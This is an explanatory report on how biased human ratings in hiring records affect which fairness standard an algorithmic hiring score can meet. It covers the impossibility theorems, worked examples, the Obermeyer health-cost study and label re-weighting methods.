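# Which fairness standard a hiring score should meet when its training labels are biased

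## How a hiring score learns from past judgements, and how those judgements go wrong

A hiring score is a number that a statistical model assigns to a job applicant, which an employer uses to rank applicants or draw up a shortlist. The model learns from records of earlier applicants and employees, such as who got a callback, who got the job, and how a manager later rated their work. If the people who made those judgements unfairly marked one group down, the score can repeat the unfairness. People who study the problem disagree about what standard the score should then meet. Some would correct the records and require the score to be accurate against the corrected version. Others would require equal selection rates, scores that mean the same thing in every group, or scores that don't change when only an applicant's group changes.

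Over 90 percent of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). Some of these tools only check résumés against a list of requirements. This report is about tools that make predictions from past data. Li, Raymond and Bergman cite a 2020 industry survey in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) in which 41 percent of US firms used algorithms to predict how well a worker would fit.

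### From applications to a shortlist

The vendor pymetrics is an unusually well-documented example because Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records of about 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees (the positive examples) from random profiles in its own database (the negative examples). The model then scored every new applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, 41.8 percent of applications were not recommended. Hiring managers were unlikely to consider these further, because a position drew 2,404 applications on average.

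Nothing in this procedure directly measures how well an applicant would do the job. The target is resemblance to people whom the employer has already hired and picked out as examples. Other employers use ratings, callbacks or length of service, but the logic is the same, and five symbols cover it:

- **X**, the features: whatever the model has about an applicant, such as game results or the text of a résumé.
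- **A**, the applicant's group, for instance sex or race.
- **Y**, the unbiased label: the label the applicant would have had without any unfair penalty. In the simplest case Y = 1 means suitable and Y = 0 unsuitable.
- **Y'**, the recorded label, the one in the employer's files.
- **S**, the score, which the model computes from X.

A model fitted to the files estimates the chance of a good recorded label, so S approximates P(Y' = 1 | X), the probability that Y' is 1 given X. The employer would rather have P(Y = 1 | X). Applicants whose score reaches a cut-off t are shortlisted (D = 1), and the rest are not (D = 0).

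Amazon's résumé-rating tool is a familiar example of a hiring score that went wrong. From 2014, a team there built 500 models to rate résumés from one to five stars, using ten years of past résumés, mostly from men. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that the system penalised the word "women's" and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon neutralised those terms but could not guarantee that the models would not penalise others, and it disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

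The penalty is usually attributed to prejudice in the hiring records. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) suggest in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that it could have arisen even from fair labels. If the models lacked some job-relevant fact that differs on average between men and women, gendered words could have served as a proxy for it. Dastin's account doesn't specify which label the models predicted, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

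### Biased labels, missing labels and unequal preparation

Suppose a company's files show good ratings for 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women. Quite different histories could have produced this gap.

One is label bias: raters gave equal candidates unequal marks. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, trace biased employee ratings to stereotypes about competence and to personal ties with managers, which favour groups already well represented in management. Audit studies, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ in a name or another sign of group, show similar penalties at the callback stage. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, give label bias a simple form. Let d be the share of suitable people in a group whom raters wrongly mark down, and u the share of unsuitable people whom they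 wrongly mark up. Then, within that group,

P(Y' = 1 | X) = (1 − d) · P(Y = 1 | X) + u · P(Y = 0 | X).

If 40 of every 100 women are suitable, and raters mark down a quarter of them and mark nobody up, 30 are recorded as suitable. The formula assumes that the rates of marking down (d) and marking up (u) depend only on group and suitability, so raters mark down a suitable engineer as often as a suitable accountant from the same group. Favier and colleagues call this a simplification, and real raters may well behave differently.

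Deleting the column for sex does not keep such a penalty out of the score, because other features act as proxies. Isley and colleagues calculated how much of the penalty gets through. Suppose raters add an average of b points to men's marks and subtract an average of b from women's. A model trained on those marks then favours the male version of an application over the female version by an extra 2b × g, where g is how much switching versions changes the probability, estimated from the features, that the applicant is a man. They tested this on text embeddings (long lists of numbers that encode a document's content) of 1,112 real applications to a master's programme. Although they left gender out of the data, g was 0.91, so nearly the whole penalty passed into the score.

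Selective labels are a separate problem. An employer learns how well people work only by hiring them, so the label, a performance rating, exists only for applicants who were hired (H = 1). Even if every rating is fair, the data may still be misleading, because past managers chose whom to hire.

Which way they mislead depends on how the managers chose. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) imagines a man who feels threatened by very competent women and hires only women who interviewed below average. If interviews predict performance and nobody recorded them, a model trained on his hires will underrate women. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, take the more usual prejudice, a manager who holds Black applicants to a higher bar. The Black employees who clear it are unusually strong in whatever the manager noticed and the files omit. A model trained on their performance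 therefore overrates other Black applicants with the same recorded features:

E(Y | X, A, H = 1) = E(Y | X, A) + selection bonus.

Here E stands for an average, and the bonus grows as the bar rises. So the more prejudiced the manager, the more the model favours the group, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. This happens only if the performance labels are fair and the model is trained only on the performance of people who were hired. If the employer instead trains the model to predict the hiring decision, or labels everyone it rejected a failure, the model reproduces the manager's prejudice against the group. The pymetrics method seems closer to predicting the hiring decision, because it uses current employees as its positive examples.

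Li and colleagues showed the effect of thin records in first-round interviews for consulting, finance and data-science jobs at a Fortune 500 company. The company learned whether applicants were worth hiring only if it interviewed them. Recruiters gave 9.4 percent of interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants. A standard model, which picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, would have cut that share to 4.2 percent. A second model, which gave extra credit to applicants for whom its predictions were uncertain, would have raised it to 24.3 percent. Li and colleagues estimated that 32 percent of the standard model's picks would have been hired, compared with 27 percent of the second model's and 10 percent of the recruiters'. The standard model was passing over many people the firm would have wanted. However, these estimates still measure quality by the firm's own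 hiring decisions, and interviewers can be biased too.

Those estimates fill in the missing outcomes using similar applicants who did get interviews, which works only if recruiters acted on nothing important outside the files. Li and colleagues had some grounds for assuming this, because recruiters worked from largely the same résumés, and applicants whom strict screeners passed did no better than those whom lenient screeners passed. When a decision-maker knows more than the files record, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range, not a single figure.

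The 40-to-30 gap could also be real. Injustices long before anyone rated them can leave groups unequally prepared. Fabris and colleagues describe job segregation that keeps women and minorities out of the posts where people gain experience, and career breaks that mostly women take because they do most of the caring for relatives. If less experience makes someone less ready for the job today, Y itself is lower, and a perfectly fair rater would record the gap. A rater who marks someone down for a career break by more than the break affects their work adds label bias to the real gap.

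The size of the gap between groups that would remain in a fair record depends partly on what we assume. Favier and colleagues set out two possible assumptions. The first is that the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each is suitable. The second is that people with the same features are equally likely to be suitable, whatever their group. Under the second assumption, base rates may still differ because the features may be unevenly spread across groups.

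Whether a difference between groups' labels is real or a result of bias also depends on what the score is meant to predict. Groups that suffer more harassment at work tend to leave sooner, and Fabris and colleagues warn that models trained to maximise length of service can penalise them for it. Length of service accurately records who stayed, but it is biased when used as a measure of ability.

### Four standards for a score

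**Demographic parity** requires the same selection rate in every group. For any two groups a and b,

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b).

If 30 percent of male applicants reach the shortlist, 30 percent of female applicants must as well. People often report the selection ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher. US regulators compare this ratio with 0.8 under the four-fifths rule. Across all positions combined, the pymetrics models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, though combining them can hide wide gaps in particular jobs.

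**Calibration** requires a score to match the outcome it predicts, in each group separately:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and group a.

Of the women who score 0.7, seven in ten are suitable, and the same goes for the men.

**Equal opportunity** looks only at suitable people:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).

A suitable woman is as likely to reach the shortlist as a suitable man.

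**Equal treatment** concerns one applicant at a time. Let T(x, a) be application x with its signals of group rewritten to point to group a. Then

S(T(x, a)) = S(T(x, b)).

One test requires a résumé's score to stay the same when its name and pronouns are changed. Isley and colleagues measure the average change in score over all applicants, which is a looser test because a boost for some women can cancel a penalty for others. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a rule they call anti-classification, which is looser in another way. In its basic form, it only forbids decisions from depending on the group column, so a model that penalises "women's chess club captain" would pass.

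An employer can check demographic parity without labels, using only its decisions and the applicants' groups. The groups can be harder to get than the decisions. In the pymetrics data, for example, about 60 percent of applicants had no race on file. The employer can also check equal treatment without labels. It changes the details that signal an applicant's group, runs the original and the changed version through the model, and compares the scores. This tests only the signals that the employer changes.

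Calibration and equal opportunity are both defined using true suitability, Y, but the employer has only the recorded judgement, Y'. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that many popular fairness measures assume the test labels are true, and that papers acknowledging possible label bias rarely measure its size. Using Y' in place of Y can make a score appear to meet a standard that it fails. In the company where 40 in 100 women are suitable but the files show 30, suppose the model has so little information that it scores every woman 0.3. The score is perfectly calibrated for women against the files, but it is ten percentage points below their true rate of suitability.

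### Unbiased labels and corrected labels

An employer can try to correct the labels first. A corrected label is an estimate of Y based on Y' and a belief about how the raters erred. If the company believes that its raters marked down a quarter of suitable women, it divides the recorded 30 percent by 0.75 and gets 40 percent, which is correct. If it assumed a tenth instead, it would get 33 percent, and if it assumed half, it would get 60 percent and conclude that women were much the stronger group. The company can't tell from its files which figure to use, and an audit study of callbacks measures a penalty at a different stage, perhaps with different raters.

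Knowing how many labels are wrong doesn't show which ones to correct. Seventy of the hundred women have a poor recorded label, ten of them wrongly, and Favier and colleagues point out that changing the wrong people's labels can take the data further from the fair data. If the penalty fell evenly, dividing each woman's predicted chance of a good label by 0.75 would correct the predictions for every kind of applicant. If it fell mainly on mothers, the same division would raise the predictions too much for childless women and too little for mothers. Isley and colleagues object to existing correction methods because those methods rely on strong assumptions about how bias enters the labels.

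Researchers can avoid this difficulty by adding the bias themselves. In the master's programme experiment, Isley and colleagues treated the admissions officers' real scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth and then added a penalty of known size. Because they had both the original labels (Y) and the biased ones (Y'), they could count exactly how many qualified women each model passed over. An employer with only its own files has to estimate the bias and correct the labels before it can make that count, so any error in the estimate affects the result.

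## Why the standards conflict, and what biased labels do to the conflict

It is usually mathematically impossible for a hiring score to meet all four standards at once, and two theorems explain why. Both assume that the labels are correct. When raters have marked one group down unfairly, the conflict in the employer's data may exist only because the labels are wrong.

### The impossibility theorem

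The theorems came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica correctly reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high-risk. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating meant the same thing in both groups, because similar shares of high-risk Black and White defendants went on to reoffend.

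Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can rarely satisfy both sides. In hiring terms, their three conditions are:

- **Calibration** within each group, as defined earlier.
- **Balance for the positive class**: suitable people get the same average score in every group. This is close to equal opportunity, but it concerns scores instead of shortlisting decisions.
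- **Balance for the negative class**: unsuitable people get the same average score in every group.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction.

A small example shows why. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are suitable. If ten women score 0.7 and the score is calibrated, seven of them are suitable, so their scores add up to the number of suitable women among them. The same holds at every score, so the men's scores must total 50 and the women's 30. Let y be the average score of suitable people and x the average score of unsuitable people. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same for men and women, so

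50y + 50x = 50 (men)

30y + 70x = 30 (women).

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If 50 women were suitable, the two equations would be identical and many solutions would work. The simplest is to score everyone 0.5, which meets all three conditions but doesn't help choose between applicants. So equal base rates allow an imperfect score to meet the conditions, but a useful score may still fail them.

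The conflict shrinks as the model's predictions improve. Suppose a calibrated score gives suitable men and women the same average, 0.7. Then unsuitable men must average 0.30 and unsuitable women 0.13. If the average for suitable people rises to 0.95, those figures fall to 0.05 and 0.02. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes this as a budget of unfairness that a calibrated score has to split between suitable and unsuitable people. It cites a 2023 study in which models, especially accurate ones, could often meet several criteria at once if small violations were allowed. It adds that the impossibility results need not hold for labels with more than two values, such as ratings on a five-point scale.

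Demographic parity conflicts with calibration more directly. A calibrated score averages 0.5 for these men and 0.3 for these women, so the groups' averages can't be equal. Perfect prediction doesn't remove the conflict, because shortlisting exactly the suitable people means shortlisting 50 men and 30 women. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), which summarises earlier results, any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ.

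Treating individuals equally doesn't avoid the conflict either. The scoring rules that Kleinberg and colleagues studied use only an applicant's features, not their group, and the theorem still applies.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result by looking at decisions instead of average scores. Her identity connects four quantities, which an employer can calculate for each group:

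- **p**, the base rate.
- **PPV** (positive predictive value), the share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable.
- **FNR** (false negative rate), the share of suitable applicants who miss the shortlist. Equal opportunity means that this is the same in every group.
- **FPR** (false positive rate), the share of unsuitable applicants who reach the shortlist.

Equal PPVs are called predictive parity. Predictive parity is related to calibration, but a calibrated score can fail it at a given cut-off. For example, most shortlisted women might score just above the cut-off while most shortlisted men score far above it.

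To derive the identity, take a group of N applicants. Of the pN who are suitable, pN(1 − FNR) reach the shortlist. Of the (1 − p)N who are unsuitable, (1 − p)N × FPR reach it. The ratio of unsuitable to suitable people on the shortlist is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

(1 − p)N × FPR = pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ, unless the shortlist contains no unsuitable people.

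Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 for both men and women. If the men's base rate is 0.5, their FPR is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. If the women's base rate is 0.3, their FPR is 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 0.086. Out of 100 men, the employer shortlists 40 of the 50 who are suitable and 10 of the 50 who are not. Out of 100 women, it shortlists 24 of the 30 who are suitable and 6 of the 70 who are not.

That makes 50 men and 30 women, a selection ratio of 0.6. The same definitions give a general formula for the selection rate:

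selection rate = p × (1 − FNR)/PPV.

So if an employer has equal PPVs and meets equal opportunity, its selection rates must differ in the same proportion as the base rates. This employer meets both standards and fails demographic parity.

The employer could equalise the FPRs while keeping the PPVs equal by bringing the men's FPR down to 0.086, but then it would pass over about 33 of the 50 suitable men. Or it could shortlist eight more unsuitable women, which would raise the women's FPR to 0.20 and lower their PPV to 24/38, or 63 percent. Chouldechova found a similarly large effect in the COMPAS data, where matching the FPRs while keeping the PPVs equal would have raised the FNR for Black defendants to around 0.7. She thought that letting the PPVs differ might be better, at least in some cases.

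My figures above have equal FNRs, but a single cut-off often produces unequal ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score with the same base rates as mine, 50 and 30 percent. At every shared cut-off, the group with the lower base rate had the higher FNR, so its suitable members were more likely to be overlooked. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) describes this as the typical pattern in hiring, college admissions and lending.

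### One set of records, two possible worlds

An employer who applies these results has to take the base rates from its records, which may be inaccurate. Chouldechova acknowledged this problem in her own data, which recorded arrests instead of offences. US police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015, so many people with no new arrest may have reoffended. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, fairness tests based on arrests may be misleading.

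Suppose, then, that the figures of 50 suitable men and 30 suitable women are only what the employer's records show. Assume the men's labels are right. There are two possibilities for the women:

- **World one**: 50 women are suitable, and raters wrongly rejected 20 of them.
- **World two**: 30 women are suitable, and the raters made no mistakes.

A model that reproduces the records exactly gives a score of 1 to the 50 men and 30 women recorded as suitable, and 0 to everyone else. The employer shortlists those who score 1. This includes all 50 suitable men in every case, and the table shows the results for the women.

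| | Tested on the records | Truth in world one | Truth in world two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable women on the shortlist | 30 of 30 | 30 of 50 | 30 of 30 |
| Suitable women among those scored 0 | 0 of 70 | 20 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| Selection ratio | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The model predicts the labels in the records perfectly, so it passes calibration, equal opportunity and every other test that compares its output with the labels. It fails only demographic parity, which doesn't use labels. In world two, these results are correct. In world one, the model fails equal opportunity because it finds only 60 percent of suitable women but all suitable men. It also fails calibration, because 29 percent of the women who score 0 are suitable.

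*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a formula for the size of this error. When the recorded label is right for everyone on the shortlist, the share of suitable people that a model appears to find is the true share times the number of truly suitable people, divided by the number recorded as suitable. In world one, 50 women are suitable and 30 are recorded as suitable, so a true share of 60 percent appears as 0.6 × 50/30 = 1, or 100 percent.

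The problem arises even if the model copies the records imperfectly. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, worked out how much error rates can change when some positive cases are missing from the labels. Their method applies to the earlier shortlist with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2. According to the records, the employer shortlists 80 percent of both suitable men and suitable women. In world one, 20 more women are suitable, but at most 6 of them can be on the shortlist, since only 6 shortlisted women are recorded as unsuitable. The employer has therefore shortlisted 24 to 30 of the 50 suitable women, or 48 to 60 percent. A score that appears to meet equal opportunity exactly would miss it by at least 20 percentage points.

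### What happens when the employer imposes parity

Now suppose the employer goes back to using the model that copies the records, but adds 20 more women to the shortlist. The model gives the same score to all 70 women not yet on it, so the employer picks the 20 at random. The shortlist then has 50 men and 50 women, and the selection ratio is 1 in both worlds.

In world one, 20 of those 70 women are suitable, so the 20 extra women would include, on average, 20 × 20/70, or about 5.7, suitable ones. The shortlist would then have the numbers a fair process would have produced, but about 36 of the women on it would be suitable and 14 unsuitable, and about 14 suitable women would still be left out. In world two, none of the 20 extra women is suitable.

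In world one, a model with finer-grained scores might do better than a random draw if the women whom raters wrongly rejected resemble those they accepted. Theorems give conditions under which a constraint can recover the right people. But *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) describes negative labels for qualified people in a disadvantaged group as one of the hardest data biases to correct.

The employer could also reach parity by removing 20 men from the original shortlist, leaving 30 men and 30 women. In world one, this would satisfy equal opportunity too, because the employer would shortlist 60 percent of the suitable people in each group. But the employer would turn away 20 suitable men without shortlisting any additional suitable women, so meeting a group standard doesn't necessarily make anyone better off.

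### Biased labels can create a conflict

In world one, the true base rates are equal, so the standards don't have to conflict. A model that predicted the unbiased labels perfectly would shortlist 50 men and 50 women and satisfy every group standard. An imperfect model could too. If its PPV were 0.8 and its FNR 0.2 in both groups, its FPR would be 0.2 in both, and it would select men and women at equal rates. The employer in world one sees a conflict between parity and accuracy only because its raters rejected 20 suitable women, but in world two the conflict is real.

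Biased labels can also hide a conflict between the standards. If 70 women were suitable and raters wrongly rejected 20 of them, the records would show 50 suitable men and 50 suitable women. The standards would look compatible, although the true base rates differed.

Equal true base rates make a fair score possible, but an employer's score trained on biased records may still be unfair. Fogliato and colleagues tested a version of this case on COMPAS. They assumed that White defendants actually reoffended as often as Black defendants, and that some White reoffenders had escaped arrest. For most of the ways those hidden reoffenders could be distributed across the risk ratings, the gaps between the groups were larger than in the arrest data.

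A shrinking gap in the recorded data also doesn't show that a model is becoming fairer. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested this with models that outline objects in images, using clean labels that the researchers deliberately corrupted. As they increased the corruption from 50 to 75 percent in a dataset of faces, the gap in accuracy between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 when measured against the clean ones. The employer in world one is in the same position as someone who has only the corrupted labels, although the study did not use hiring data.

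### The records alone can't identify the world

Worlds one and two produce identical records, so no one can tell them apart by analyzing those records. Data on more applicants wouldn't help if the raters kept making the same mistakes. An employer who assumes that base rates are equal, or that its raters were fair, is relying on something outside the data, and the choice between these assumptions is partly moral.

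More detailed records can sometimes rule out a world. Favier and colleagues give an example, again assuming that raters' errors depend only on group and suitability. In their invented data, 45 of 63 men and 10 of 37 women have positive labels. Every man with a PhD has a positive label, and no man with only a bachelor's degree does. If raters had wrongly rejected suitable men at some fixed rate, some men with PhDs would have negative labels. If they had wrongly accepted unsuitable men, some men with only bachelor's degrees would have positive ones. So the men's labels must be right, and 71 percent of men are suitable.

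Two-thirds of the women with PhDs have a positive label, so raters rejected at most a third of suitable women. That means at most 41 percent of women are suitable (10/37 divided by 2/3), so the base rates can't be equal under these assumptions. The data do fit a different kind of fair world, in which men and women with the same degree are equally likely to be suitable and raters rejected a third of the suitable women.

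Such a test needs accurate estimates of how often each kind of applicant gets a positive label, and it doesn't work if raters' errors depend on qualifications. Even when the test shows that a fair world is possible, the records usually aren't enough to determine how biased the raters were. In a second invented dataset, the true share of suitable people could have been the same in each group at any value between one-third and two-thirds.

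An employer can instead ask how much bias it would take to overturn a finding. COMPAS passed a standard test of calibration, but Fogliato and colleagues found that just 20 undetected White reoffenders, all rated 8 out of 10 for risk, would have been enough to make it fail. They also built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing data that appeared to overestimate the risk for White offenders, but it could have been calibrated if 6.9 percent of White reoffenders had gone undetected. Neither figure measures how much bias there actually was, and *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that this kind of analysis can give false reassurance when its assumptions are unrealistic.

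The employer needs evidence from outside the biased labels to find out which world it is in. *Fairness On The Ground* describes a method from psychology for detecting bias in human judgements, but it requires a separate source of correct answers. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that such answers exist for some outcomes and not others. Nobody can observe whether a past admissions decision was correct, but a university can later observe whether a student graduated with good grades. An employer can likewise track how the people it hires perform, but in world one this would miss the 20 women whom raters wrongly rejected.

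## The case for correcting the target first

Because biased labels can make an unfair score look fair, some researchers start with what the model predicts. If a model accurately predicts an unfair rating, they argue, the problem is the rating, and the employer should replace it with a better measure of suitability and then train for accuracy as usual. In world one, where raters had wrongly rejected 20 suitable women, a model that predicted suitability itself would find those 20 without a quota, and the employer would give up nothing it wanted.

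### The health-care precedent

The best evidence for this view comes from medicine. US hospitals use commercial risk scores to pick patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

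The model didn't use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, and its predictions were well calibrated. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses because they received less care. Any accurate prediction of cost would therefore have understated their need.

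Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much this mattered by simulating the replacement of healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above that percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real tool would have to predict, so the researchers also trained three new models, again without race, that differed only in their target. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

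| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model that predicted illness was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, so which model counts as more accurate depends on the programme's purpose.

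The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost. By their measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, and the new target cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. Some improvement was bound to follow because the target now included health, but the team achieved it with the same features and training process. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable" and named supervisors' ratings in hiring as another label with this problem.

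Human review had corrected little of the bias. Doctors could decide for themselves whom to enrol, and 19.2 percent of the patients they enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3 percent if patients with similar scores had been enrolled at random, and 26.9 percent if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen. An employer shouldn't assume that hiring managers will correct a biased shortlist.

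### Better ratings

For rejected applicants, an employer has nothing comparable to the diagnoses, blood tests and blood-pressure readings the hospital had for the patients it scored. The employer can switch to a more objective outcome for the people it hired, such as sales or attendance, or try to get fairer ratings.

One way to get fairer ratings is to collect several for each person under a fixed rubric. Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022), in *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, describe how the testing company Aspiring Minds, which employs two of them, did this for a tool that scores video interviews. At least three raters scored each video, and the model learned from their average. The company dropped raters whose scores correlated poorly with other raters' scores and differed from them by an average of more than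 one point on a five-point scale. Averaging reduces the effect of one rater's quirks but can't remove a prejudice that most raters share, and dropping outliers might remove the one rater who doesn't share it.

Another approach is to estimate how graders differ and subtract the difference. Teodorescu and colleagues asked 926 people in the US and 1,133 people with human-resources experience in India to judge recorded interviews and complete personality questionnaires. In both countries, graders who relied on their feelings gave higher scores, as did those who always sought the best option instead of settling for a good one. These results mostly concern leniency, which raises everyone's score and harms no group if the employer assigns graders at random. Label bias arises when a grader's traits affect men's and women's scores differently. There was some sign of this among the Indian graders but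 not the US graders. In India, the effect of a grader's belief in their own cultural superiority depended strongly on the applicant's gender.

The proposed correction treats each grade as an ideal grade plus the grader's bias, and assumes that the bias disappears as the grader's measured traits approach zero. The employer compares the machine's scores with those of graders in the lowest 5, 10 and 15 percent on these traits, then extrapolates the average difference to a trait level of zero. The result is the machine's estimated bias, which the employer subtracts from the machine's scores.

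Teodorescu and colleagues call the method preliminary and admit that it relies on a strong assumption, that the machine is equally biased for every candidate. That assumption seems to me to defeat the purpose, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the ranking unchanged. An employer could estimate the bias separately for men and women, but it would have to trust that graders with low trait scores judge both fairly. The study had no record of how candidates later performed, so it couldn't show which graders were right.

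### Re-weighting the old records

An employer that can't collect new ratings may try to recover fair ones from the old. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, do this by changing how much each record counts in training, without editing any labels. They assume that the unbiased labels exactly satisfy a chosen fairness standard, and that the recorded labels are as close to the unbiased ones as their degree of unfairness allows. They base the second assumption on the idea that even prejudiced raters mostly try to be accurate. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

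These assumptions determine the form of the bias:

P(Y = y | x) ∝ P(Y' = y | x) · exp(Σ λₖcₖ(x, y)).

Each function cₖ expresses a fairness constraint, and each λₖ is a number that reflects how far the records violate it. In the simplest case, the constraint is demographic parity and the employer corrects the labels of one group only. The formula then becomes a rule about odds, meaning the chance of a good label divided by the chance of a bad one. For everyone in that group,

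unbiased odds = e^λ × recorded odds.

In training, a good label in this group gets the weight e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and a bad label gets 1/(1 + e^λ). Everyone else's labels get a weight of one half. Jiang and Nachum prove that, if their assumptions hold, training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on unbiased labels, though with a somewhat different mix of applicants. The employer finds λ by repetition:

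1. Train a model with equal weights.
2. Measure how far the group's selection rate falls below the overall rate.
3. Raise λ in proportion to the shortfall.
4. Recalculate the weights, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose good labels go to 50 of 100 men, 25 of 50 women with degrees, and 5 of 50 women without degrees. The process converges to e^λ = 3, so women's good labels get a weight of 0.75 and their bad ones 0.25. For women with degrees, the odds of being suitable rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or a 75 percent chance. For women without degrees, they rise from 1:9 to 1:3, or 25 percent. The estimated number of suitable women across both groups is then 50, the same as for men.

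The result is also 50 if the raters instead marked down 40 percent of suitable women regardless of education. Dividing the recorded rates by 0.6 then gives suitability rates of 83 percent for women with degrees and 17 percent for those without. Both corrections give the same total number of suitable women but divide it differently between the two education groups.

Jiang and Nachum tested re-weighting on five public datasets with four fairness standards, and it left the smallest violation in 15 of the 20 comparisons with other methods. In census data used to predict high incomes, it cut the violation of demographic parity from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2 to 16.5 percent. In data on local crime rates, the error rate rose from 11.6 to 30.1 percent. But these errors are disagreements with the recorded labels, which the method assumes are biased, so they don't show whether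 the models came closer to the truth.

In one experiment where the true labels were known, Jiang and Nachum took images of handwritten digits, changed the labels of a random 20 percent of the training images to "2", and gave the method the true share of 2s, 10 percent. The re-weighted model was right on 96.2 percent of test images, compared with 88.2 percent for an uncorrected model and 97.9 percent for one trained on the true labels. This is encouraging, especially as random relabelling isn't the kind of minimal distortion that the theory assumes. However, an employer doesn't know the corresponding figure, the true share of suitable women.

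### Unbiased with respect to what?

Even an employer with unlimited data would have to decide which unfairness to remove. A manager might rate a cashier 5 out of 10 when a fair rater would give her a 6 for her scanning speed and attendance. She would have earned a 7 if her manager had treated her like her colleagues, and an 8 if she had also had the same schooling and early jobs as they did. Correcting her rating to 6 removes the effect of the manager's prejudice, correcting it to 7 also removes the effect of unequal chances to perform, and correcting it to 8 also removes the effect of unequal preparation.

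Research on job performance suggests that removing raters' prejudice may narrow racial gaps in performance scores less than one might expect. McKay and McDaniel (2006), in *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance*, combined 97 studies of US employees and found that White employees scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on average than Black employees. The gap was 0.28 for subjective ratings and 0.22 for objective measures, a smaller difference than we would expect if prejudiced ratings caused most of the gap. The gap varied more with the kind of performance measured: it was 0.53 on tests of job knowledge and 0.09 for absence and lateness.

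Other reviews disagree about how the gaps on subjective and objective measures compare. According to McKay and McDaniel, Chung-Yan and Cronshaw (2002) found a gap of 0.30 on subjective measures and 0.12 on objective ones. Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003), in *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance*, found that the gaps on objective measures were similar or somewhat larger.

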